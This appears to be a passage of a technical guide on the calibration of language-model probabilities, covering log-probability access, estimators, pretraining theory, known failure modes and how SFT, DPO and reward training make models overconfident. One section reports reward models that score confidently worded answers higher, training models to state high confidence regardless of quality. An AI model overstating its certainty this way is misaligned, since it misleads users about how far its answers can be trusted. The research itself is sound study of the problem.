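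Google offers log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives in Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). According to the reference page of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, the number of alternatives can range from 1 to 20. Google Cloud notes that the chosen token may not be among the top candidates, so a program should read the chosen token from its own field.

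Access can also depend on which Google interface a developer uses. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that the newer Interactions API lacks log-probability settings. In an older thread, *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Gemini 1.5 Flash hit a daily limit on log-probability requests after three calls. That limit may no longer apply, but quotas are worth checking before a large evaluation.

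These limits affect the estimators differently. The whole-response means need only the chosen tokens' probabilities. Option letters and P(True) need particular tokens to appear in the returned list. If an option letter is missing, we know only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed. MC Dropout requires access to the weights. Semantic confidence needs only repeated responses, without their probabilities. The other choice for a closed model is verbalised confidence (see "What overconfident probabilities do to abstention and routing").

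### Choosing by task

| Task | Confidence to read | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered options, answered directly | Normalised letter probabilities, with the start of the reply prefilled | None |
| Short answer in free text | Semantic confidence | Ten or more short responses |
| Single answer after a chain of reasoning | Geometric mean over the whole response, or semantic confidence if the budget allows | None, or ten or more long responses |
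| Code or other output that is hard to group by meaning | P(True), with examples in the prompt | One more pass, with a longer prompt |

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer tokens is best avoided as a measure of confidence unless labelled data are available to correct it. If it is practical to run two estimators, they can be compared on the same few hundred labelled answers. The one with the lower Brier score is the better choice, provided its score is also lower than that of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

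## Where the probabilities of pretrained models are reliable and where they fail

Base models are usually well calibrated when they answer a familiar kind of question directly, in a letter, a word or a sentence. This follows from their training loss under some assumptions, and large tests support it. Most exceptions occur where one of those assumptions fails.

### Why log loss favours calibration

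The model in the earlier example is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% on all of these questions would cut the expected log loss from 0.696 to 0.673, if the loss is computed only on whether the response gives the model's most likely answer. The model wouldn't need to learn any new facts, because the same adjustment applies to every question in the group.

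Nakkiran and colleagues extend this reasoning to answers in free text. They treat all responses with the same meaning as one class. The confidence $c$ is the total probability of the most likely class, which is the quantity that semantic confidence estimates. They then consider adjustments that reweight every response $z$ to a question $x$:

$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)\,\mathbf{1}[z \text{ is in the top class}]}$$

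Here $\tau$ can be any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1. A negative value lowers the probabilities of all responses in the top class by the same factor. In the example, $\tau = -0.44$ lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6.

A model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment of this kind lowers its expected loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if it is locally loss-optimal on that set. To see why, take the questions with confidence $c$ and call the model's accuracy on them $a$. The adjustment changes the expected loss by

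$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

The slope of this curve at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. If the model is overconfident ($c > a$), the slope is positive, so a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. If it is underconfident ($c < a$), the slope is negative, so a small positive $\tau$ lowers it. If $c = a$, the slope is zero, and since the curve is convex, no value of $\tau$ gives a lower loss than $\tau = 0$. Similarly, a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally loss-optimal.

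*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a simpler argument of the same type. It multiplies all response probabilities above a certain threshold by the same factor. If a model can approximate this rescaling, then by the end of training the rescaling should do little to reduce its loss. Because the argument uses only one threshold, it supports a weaker kind of calibration than ECE measures.

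### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorem doesn't show that pretraining produces a calibrated model. That conclusion depends on two further claims, which Nakkiran and colleagues have only partly proved.

The first assumption is that training finds the easy improvements, so a base model ends up close to locally loss-optimal for any adjustment it could easily learn. Earlier theoretical work supports a similar claim. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then those adjustments would barely reduce the loss of the lowest-loss network in a slightly larger family. Pretraining may not find the lowest-loss network, so this result supports the assumption by analogy but doesn't prove it.

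The second claim is that the adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it would have to make the adjustment through its token probabilities. For each candidate token, the original probability has to be multiplied by

$$1 - g + g\,e^{\tau}$$

and the results rescaled to sum to one. Here $g$ is the chance that a response continuing with that token will end up in the top class. To become less confident in Paris, the model must lower the token "Paris", but also "It's", to the extent that "It's" leads to Paris. So it needs an estimate of $g$ from the first token on. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small extra circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities from these estimates. They don't prove that training would produce such a circuit.

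The model has to be able to predict which answer it will give before it starts to write, even if it can't identify the right answer. This is plausible for a question like the capital of France, but less so for a problem that takes ten steps to solve.

The argument also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. Models aren't pretrained only on trivia questions, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the training text is varied enough for the model to behave as if it had trained on each test set. The model must also be able to tell the test sets apart to be calibrated on several at once. This is easy when one contains trivia and another arithmetic.

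The same theory could explain why Guo and colleagues found image classifiers to be overconfident. Developers of image classifiers care more about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on held-out data starts to rise, whereas developers of language models monitor this loss and stop before it rises.

### Evidence from direct answers

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) tested question-answering models such as Google's T5 and found that their probabilities for candidate answers poorly predicted which answers were correct. Phrasing each answer in several ways and adding retrieved evidence to the question improved calibration.

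Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found much better calibration in base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, using questions with lettered answer options. They tested the models on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many researchers, as well as on MMLU and three other sets. Calibration error fell with model size in almost all cases, and it fell further when the prompt contained five worked examples. They found no clear relation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks. They also turned the tasks into true-or-false questions by pairing each correct option with a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated on these too, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. OpenAI's calibration chart for GPT-4, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints, also shows good calibration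 before reinforcement learning.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested answers in free text. They ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets, with up to 10,000 from each:

| Dataset | Questions |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | Mostly competition-level mathematics |
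| TriviaQA | Trivia |
| SimpleQA | Facts chosen because GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o found them hard |

Each prompt had five examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, answer in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, reason step by step before answering. The researchers computed semantic confidence from 50 responses per question.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models were not better calibrated, because a weak model can be calibrated by being unsure. If it gets 10% of SimpleQA right, its average confidence only has to be about 0.1. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of option letters, so the two results don't conflict. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and a comparison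 of one Mistral model at three stages of training helps identify the cause (see "How post-training makes token probabilities overconfident").

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed. With it they trained five Qwen2.5 base models, of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to state at once the answer that the original model would have reached on a GSM8K question. The training targets were the original model's own 50 answers to each question, whether right or wrong. On 2,000 held-out questions, they measured the gap

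$$\text{log loss of the predictions} - \text{semantic entropy of the original answers}$$

which is zero if the prediction is perfect. With five models and three response styles, they had 15 cases to compare. Cases with a small gap also had low calibration error. The gap and the error were both large when the models reasoned step by step, and also when the smallest model wrote full sentences.

The result fits the theory, but it is a correlation from one model family and one dataset. The test could still be useful for new kinds of questions because it doesn't need labelled answers. A large gap is a reason to distrust semantic confidence on those questions.

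### A calibrated model still gives false answers

If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with confidence 0.9, about 100 of them will be wrong, and the confidence doesn't show which ones. A model can also be calibrated on a whole set of questions but not on part of it. Among these 1,000 answers, for example, the model could be right on 95% of the history questions and 85% of the law questions.

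Some errors are a consequence of calibration. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied arbitrary facts, such as a person's date of birth, which nobody could work out from the rest of the training text. They proved that a calibrated model must make up such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the dates of birth in the text appear only once, a calibrated model will invent roughly 20% or more of the dates of birth it generates, even if the text contains no errors. Their analysis does not show that calibration causes errors about facts that appear repeatedly, or about arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer.

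A system that never makes things up would be easy to build. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would not be calibrated in the sense these proofs use, which compares a model's output with the distribution of the text it learned from. Pretraining promotes calibration in this sense, which is a different goal from avoiding false statements.

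### Underconfidence after step-by-step reasoning

In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, base models were most clearly miscalibrated when they reasoned before answering. They were underconfident on both mathematics datasets, although base models that answered the same questions directly were calibrated.

If 30 of 50 responses to a problem end in 12, and errors in the working lead the other 20 to various wrong numbers, the most common answer, 12, has a confidence of 0.6. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, even when its share was modest, so the confidence was too low by nearly 40 points. The 0.6 matches the chance that a randomly picked response is right, but it understates the chance that the most common answer is right.

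Training could remove this error if the model learned to raise the probability of every response that will end in 12, starting from the first token. This adjustment is not easy to learn, because before doing the working, the model can't predict that most of its attempts will lead to 12. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration.

On a reliability diagram, this failure appears as a curve well above the diagonal, with accuracy near 100% at moderate confidence. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, so the direction of the error needs checking for each model and task. Answers meant to be direct also need checking, because some models, especially from the Qwen family, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt called for a single word. The researchers had to remove those responses.

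### Option letters, positions and labels

The probability of an option letter depends partly on the letter itself and on its place in the list. In the question about the planet with the shortest year, Mercury had a probability of 0.81 at temperature 1. If the model also added 1 to the logit of option A, Mercury's probability would be 0.92 if Mercury were option A and 0.68 if Venus were, even though the model's knowledge of the planets would be the same.

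*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that models favour the answer label "A" partly because many English sentences start with that word. To test this, the researchers labelled some options "I", another common first word. When both labels were present, small models favoured "I" over "A". Using letters that are about equally common in ordinary text reduced the label bias somewhat but increased the bias towards certain answer positions. Models of all sizes had statistically significant biases towards both letters and positions on most of the survey questions.

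*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) separates letter bias from position bias. Shuffling the letters, so that B could label an option at any position in the list, hardly changed the overall bias. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the option reduced it markedly, which suggests the letters are a main cause. The remaining bias varied by model and task. For Llama 2 13B and 70B, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of three benchmarks, perhaps because the letter and position biases had been partly cancelling each other out.

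The favoured option also differs between models. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which moved the right answer to each of the four positions, some models avoided D instead of favouring A. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, found little or no such bias in GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 appeared to favour the second option, and DeepSeek V3 chose the last one less often than the others. These are post-trained models, so the problem doesn't disappear with further training. Labels elsewhere in the prompt can have a similar effect. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the sample answer "C" made Llama 2 70B favour C.

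Overall metrics can hide this bias. In the pedagogy benchmark, where the right answers were spread about evenly over the four letters, accuracy in the original order was very close to the average over all four positions. Calibration error can also be low if a model is overconfident when it picks A and underconfident when it picks D. A better check is to average each letter's probability over many questions and compare it with how often that letter is right. If A is right 25% of the time but gets an average probability of 0.35, the model favours A. Another check is to reorder the options and see whether the probabilities move with the answers. Some methods can remove the bias without labelled answers (see "Correcting the probabilities without labels").

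### Mistakes that are common in the training text

A base model that fits its training text perfectly also reproduces the text's mistakes. If 80% of writers answer each question in a set with a myth, the model's top answers to those questions would have a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of zero.

Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, because its correct answers differ from what people usually write. They did not test this. Kadavath and colleagues, however, had found their large base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the answer options. This may be because listed options make the prompt look like an exam, and in the training text correct answers follow exam questions more often than they follow casual remarks. If so, the model imitates different parts of the training text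 depending on the question's format, and good calibration with listed options may not carry over to free text.

These mistakes are typically high-confidence wrong answers that match a popular belief. To detect them, an evaluator needs questions on which popular belief and fact differ, with a trustworthy answer key.

### Probabilities that do not follow numbers in the prompt

Sometimes the prompt determines the right probability. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) uses about 200,000 short texts of this kind. In one, a person picks a marble blindly from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the text breaks off just before the colour. Red should get a probability of 99/197, or about 0.503, but GPT-4o gave it 0.997.

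The main calibration scores are for post-trained models, which the researchers had explicitly told to match the numbers. A rule that always gave the more numerous option a probability of 0.7 scored better than all of these models on both the colour problems and a second set of word problems. Word choice and order often affected the models' probabilities more than the numbers did. For example, with 51 purple and 98 white objects, GPT-4o mini gave purple a probability of 0.998.

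The evidence on base models is less direct. On the colour problems, the eight base models gave the two named colours only 30% to 54% of the total probability, and the rest went to other continuations. This makes the ratio between the two colours hard to interpret.

Lovering and colleagues also counted how often each number occurs in Dolma, a public text collection of three trillion tokens, as a stand-in for the models' unpublished training data. For all eight base models, calibration was worse when the two numbers in a problem differed more in frequency, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.71 on the colour problems. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to number frequency, but small numbers are more common in text, so numbers that differ greatly in frequency often differ greatly in size too. A model that ignored the numbers and split its probability evenly would also do worst on problems where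 the numbers differ greatly in size. On a third set of problems, which asked for a random number from a given range, the correlation was reversed.

It is debatable whether this is a failure of pretraining. Log loss rewards a model for matching what writers put next, and writers who mention 98 blue and 99 red marbles have no reason to choose the colour in that proportion. Lovering and colleagues call their standard a normative assumption. Either way, the probabilities may not match the odds. One can detect the problem by swapping the names or the order of the options while keeping the counts attached to the right names, and then by changing only the counts. The probabilities should respond only to the second change. If they fail either test, it is safer to calculate the odds directly from the counts.

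### Entropy drift over long responses

The last failure develops gradually as a base model writes. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) first described it in GPT-2 and an older type of network. For generated text, one can define calibration as a match between two averages:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{model's text}}[-\ln p(\text{token})]}_{\text{entropy per token}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[-\ln p(\text{token})]}_{\text{log loss per token}}$$

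Entropy measures how uncertain the model is while writing, and log loss measures how badly it predicts what people write. If entropy is higher than log loss, the model is underconfident and its text tends to become incoherent. If entropy is lower, the text tends to become repetitive.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured the average log loss on human text and the average entropy of the models' own text for base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples of each kind. As the text went on, the log loss stayed level or fell slightly, but the entropy kept rising.

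The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. During training a model always continues human text, but in use it continues its own, including any odd token it has just written. Cao and colleagues describe this with a toy model that has seen $m$ training tokens. If it writes a token that it saw only once, it derails, and everything after that is close to random. When the frequency of a token falls with its rank $i$ as $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of derailing at each step shrinks with more data as

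$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

The measured $\alpha$ for code was 1.5, so ten times the data cuts the chance by a little more than half. For the stories, $\alpha$ was 1.11, and ten times the data cuts it by only about a fifth, because more text keeps adding new rare words.

The real models behaved similarly. In the newer families, the gap between entropy and log loss shrank as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.13 for the two kinds of prose and −0.35 for code. In the older families, it hardly shrank for prose. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to confirm the link with $\alpha$. Still, based on these results, larger models seem unlikely to solve the problem for prose.

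Sampling at a temperature below 1 lowers the entropy, but it also makes the model worse at predicting human text. Cao and colleagues prove that it is possible in principle to correct the entropy without making these predictions worse. Their procedure would need a separate predictor of future entropy for every position and every candidate token, so it isn't practical.

Entropy drift affects any score that averages token probabilities over a whole response. If the entropy per token rises from 2.0 to 2.5 nats, the typical geometric mean of the token probabilities falls from 0.135 to 0.082, even if the content is no less accurate. Longer responses from a base model will then look less reliable because they are longer. One can check for drift by plotting the average of $-\ln p$ by token position for both the model's responses and human text of the same kind. A gap that widens with position indicates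 drift.

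## How post-training makes token probabilities overconfident

Pretraining keeps a base model's probabilities close to the frequency of right answers on familiar questions, because a gap between the two raises the log loss. Preference and reward training replace that loss with a score for the responses the model produces. If one answer is somewhat more likely to score well than another, the model gets the best average score by giving it nearly every time. Training therefore pushes that answer's probability towards 1, although the answer is no more likely to be right than before.

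### What a reward does to a calibrated model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, each response $y$ gets a reward $r(y)$, usually from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's judgements. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the text stays fluent. Training then maximises

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

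The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. The starting model has often already been fine-tuned, but this doesn't change the algebra.

To find the best distribution, move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(p) = -\beta \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

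The denominator doesn't sum to one, so divide it by its total, $Z$, and call the result $p_{\text{new}}$:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \qquad J(p) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{new}})$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $p$, and the KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $p = p_{\text{new}}$. For two answers A and B, $Z$ cancels:

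$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(A)}{p_{\text{new}}(B)} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{base}}(A)}{p_{\text{base}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

Reward training therefore adds the reward gap, divided by $\beta$, to the log-odds between the answers.

Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. A calibrated base model gives A a probability of 0.70 on each question. Post-training then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the model has to use the same probabilities for the whole group, only the average rewards matter, which are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With $\beta = 0.1$, this gap of 0.4 raises the log-odds of A by $0.4/\beta = 4$, from 0.85 to 4.85, and its probability from 0.70 to 0.992. A is still right on 70% of the questions, so the model is now overconfident by 29 percentage points.

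The training has increased accuracy, as intended. An answer sampled from the base model is right 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), and one sampled from the new model is right almost 70% of the time. The expected log loss rises from 0.61 to 1.46, but it is no longer part of the training objective.

The table repeats the calculation for other groups of questions. In each row, the base model is calibrated, so its probability for A equals how often A is correct.

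| Accuracy of A | Reward gap | New probability at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.769 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.647 | 0.917 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.777 | 0.992 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.952 | 0.99996 |

The overconfidence at $\beta = 0.1$ is largest for answers that are right 60 to 70% of the time. It is smaller for answers that are almost always right, because their confidence has little room to rise. The order of the rows doesn't change, so in this idealised case the model ranks its answers as well as before, but most of its confidence values now fall in a narrow range near 1.

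The formula has the same form as the adjustments in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of base models, which multiply the probability of the top answers by $e^{\tau}$. In the earlier example, a $\tau$ of −0.44 lowered an overconfident model's log loss. Here the reward produces a $\tau$ of +4 in an already calibrated model.

These numbers show the direction of the effect but not its size in a real model, because training may stop well before the optimum and a real reward also depends on tone, length and format.

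### The change in complete models

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* charts the model's calibration on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but the post-trained model's reliability curve was clearly off the diagonal. The second chart shows the combined effect of the whole post-training process. GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer official figures are hard to find. None of the nine later reports in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's 2026 review includes such a comparison. Three of the nine cover Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, so the evidence for these families comes from outside researchers.

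Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models from these families on MMLU. They ran each post-trained model twice, first with the same plain prompt as the base model and then with its own chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. The table gives the ECE for each case, and the last column gives the share of wrong answers with the chat template.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template | Error rate, chat template |
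|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.271 |

On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points with the plain prompt, and the chat template added another 2.7. These increases appear in the paper with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. ECE more than tripled. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with the plain prompt and by another 1.1 with the chat template.

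Most of the change is in the model's weights, so switching off the chat template won't undo it. The template's effect ranged from almost nothing for Qwen3 4B to 5 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of that effect could come from wording, because the chat prompt also included an instruction to answer the question, while the plain prompt only introduced it.

A model that gives every answer a confidence of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate, which is the highest ECE possible for a model that is overconfident throughout. Both Gemma models have an ECE about equal to their error rate, and their probabilities carry almost no information about how often they are right. The Llama models' ECE is only about half their error rate, so two post-trained models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how far their probabilities have moved.

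Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured P(True) by proposing each of the four options in turn and asking the model whether it was correct. Average ECE was 0.096 for the base models, 0.272 for the post-trained models with the plain prompt, and 0.288 with the chat template. Post-training worsened calibration for all six models, while the template improved it for three and worsened it for three. P(True) is poorly calibrated partly because models are overconfident in answers that appear as their own (see "Correcting the probabilities without labels").

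*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* is an older comparison that covers more tasks. It tested Llama and Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters against their post-trained versions, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat. The seven tasks included MMLU, common-sense questions, logic puzzles and film reviews. Every post-trained model had a higher average ECE than its base model. As model size increased, the accuracy gap between base and post-trained models shrank or even reversed, but the calibration gap remained.

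That study also found that, without examples in the prompt, the base models were underconfident because they gave much of their probability to responses that didn't start with an answer letter. Adding five examples fixed this and left them well calibrated. In the post-trained models, examples changed the format of the response but hardly improved calibration. Comparing the models without examples, using unnormalised letter probabilities, can therefore make the base model look worse calibrated than it is and understate how much post-training harms calibration.

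### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually the first stage of post-training, trains the model on example responses. It uses the same log loss as pretraining, so the argument about rewards doesn't apply to it. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory allows for calibration after SFT, as long as the training examples resemble the questions the model is later asked. Instruction datasets often don't meet this condition because they are small and their examples are similar to each other.

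Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that SFT alone can worsen calibration. They trained LLaMA 7B on two sets of instructions and measured its ECE on three tasks: predicting a token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. One set, Alpaca, contains 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. The other, OpenAssistant, contains conversations written by volunteers. The researchers cut both sets to the same size to compare them.

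Fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration more than fine-tuning on OpenAssistant on all three tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because Alpaca's examples are more alike. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed tighter clusters. They present the link to calibration as an intuition, and the two datasets also differ in other ways.

Calibration generally got worse with each pass through the data. On MMLU, the first pass over OpenAssistant lowered ECE below the original model's, perhaps because the model had learned to follow the question format, but ECE then rose quickly. In pretraining, however, the researchers found that more steps mostly improved calibration. Repetition probably explains the difference. A model that sees a small dataset several times can keep lowering its loss on those examples by becoming more certain of them, while its loss on new questions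 rises, as happens with overtrained image classifiers.

Training with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone, limited the damage. Further passes then often changed ECE by only about 0.001.

SFT does not always cause overconfidence. Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, has a public version from each stage of its training. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration* found that SFT hardly changed the probabilities that Mistral 7B assigned to option letters on MMLU, and that the SFT version was the only post-trained model in the study that kept its base model's calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the semantic confidence of the same line of models on full-sentence answers, and also found that the SFT version was much better calibrated than the final one.

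Fine-tuning can improve calibration in models that read images as well as text. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared versions of LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen-VL before and after fine-tuning on several sets of questions about images, and found that calibration improved more often than it got worse. LLaVA had completed only its first stage of training before this fine-tuning, so it may have been poor at the task. A model that hasn't yet learned a task has more to gain from training than a fluent base model answering exam questions.

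### Preference pairs and preference collapse

In Zephyr, the sharp rise in confidence came in the second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method skips the reward model and trains on pairs of responses, one of which a person or another model preferred. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta) \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{p(y_w)}{p(y_l)} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y_w)}{p_{\text{base}}(y_l)}$$

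where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\Delta$ is how much the log-odds in favour of $y_w$ have grown since the start of DPO.

This log loss promotes calibration of $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, but not of the probability that the model gives to a response. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and the starting model finds the two equally likely. The expected loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.7$, so $\Delta$ has to be $0.85/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the model chooses A over B 70% of the time, matching people's preferences. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds of A over B increase by 8.5, and the model chooses A 99.98% of the time.

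Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse and state it as an inequality:

$$\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p(y_w \mid x) + p(y_l \mid x)} > \mathbb{P}(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

The left side is the model's preference for $y_w$ over $y_l$, and the right side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. Sparse labels can make the collapse worse. If a pair appears only once, with one person's choice, the data don't include the three people in ten who would have chosen differently, so the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows.

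Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to exam questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. They tested three DPO-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mixture of three multiple-choice sets and found ECEs of 0.156, 0.195 and 0.201. They chose these models for their poor calibration, so the figures don't represent DPO models in general. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent in their tests, although its ECE with the chat template in the table above falls within the same range. The high ECEs are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it, because a model can become overconfident for other reasons.

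A small experiment in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* comes closer to the cause. The researchers trained Llama 7B on a very simple task, in which the question named a word and the model had to give the letter of the option that contained it. They varied what the model could learn from the examples:

| Training | What the loss or the preference depended on |
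|---|---|
| SFT, format only | The opening bracket before the letter |
| SFT, choice only | The letter |
| SFT, both | The bracket and the letter |
| DPO, format only | "(A)" preferred to "It's (A)" |
| DPO, choice only | The right letter preferred to a wrong one, in the same format |
| DPO, both | Letter and format together |

On MMLU, training on the format alone left accuracy, confidence and ECE close to those of the base model with examples in its prompt. All four versions trained on the letter were overconfident, and DPO on the letter alone was the worst.

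The word-matching task teaches nothing about law or chemistry, so the rise in confidence on MMLU can't come from new knowledge. Near-certainty is justified on the training task, where the right answer is always visible in the prompt, and the model plausibly carries it over to questions where it isn't justified. This would also explain why SFT on the letters caused overconfidence despite its log loss. The experiment used one old model and an artificial task, and the researchers call it a proof of concept, but it suggests that teaching a model how to format its answers is much safer for calibration than teaching it which answer to choose.

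### Does reinforcement learning add to the damage?

The evidence on reinforcement learning from human feedback is conflicting. AlpacaFarm, another chat model with public versions from each stage, started from the original Llama 7B. Its confidence on MMLU rose during SFT and again during reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues started from the same base model and found no significant increase in ECE when they applied reinforcement learning after SFT on Alpaca, even over three passes.

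Two features of Zhu and colleagues' experiment could explain the difference. They used LoRA for the reinforcement learning to save computation, and LoRA had prevented most of the damage during SFT. They also started from the version that three passes over Alpaca had made poorly calibrated, so it had less calibration to lose. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always worsen calibration, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless when it changes all the weights of a well-calibrated model.

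No single post-training stage causes overconfidence in every model, but anyone with access to a model's intermediate versions can check which stage is responsible in that model. They can take a few hundred multiple-choice questions, find the two most likely answer letters in the base model, and compute the log-odds between those two letters in the base model and in each later version. If the log-odds in favour of the first letter rise sharply at one stage while accuracy barely changes, that stage is the likely cause.

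### Reward models that favour confident wording

The worked example assumed a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right. But Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that the reward models they examined tended to give higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, regardless of quality. Training against such a reward teaches a model to express high confidence.

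This bias mainly affects verbalised confidence, but the formula shows how it changes token probabilities too. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write "It's Lima" and "I think it's Lima", and the reward model scores the first version 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the confident version grow by a factor of $e^2$, and its share rises from 50% to 88%. The model's odds between Lima and other cities need not change, but any measure based on the probability of the exact response will go up, because the model now concentrates its probability on one phrasing of the same answer.

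Semantic confidence avoids this problem by counting both versions as Lima, but it does not avoid the rise in the worked example, which concerns the choice between answers. Comparing how often the base and post-trained models hedge on the same questions can detect the change in wording, and comparing the share of samples that give each answer, regardless of wording, can detect the change in choice.

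### Rewards for a correct final answer

Developers increasingly use what is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. The reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, as in the 70/30 example. A flawless checker would remove the errors of a learned reward model but not the overconfidence, because the answer that is right 70% of the time would still earn the higher average reward.

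One sign of this process is a loss of entropy, meaning the model's output becomes less varied. In the example, the entropy over the two answers falls from 0.61 to 0.05 nats. Without a KL penalty, the optimum for answers of unequal accuracy puts all the probability on the better one, so the entropy is zero.

But entropy over answers is different from entropy over text. If two lines of reasoning reach the same result, they get the same reward, so the exact optimum leaves their relative probabilities unchanged:

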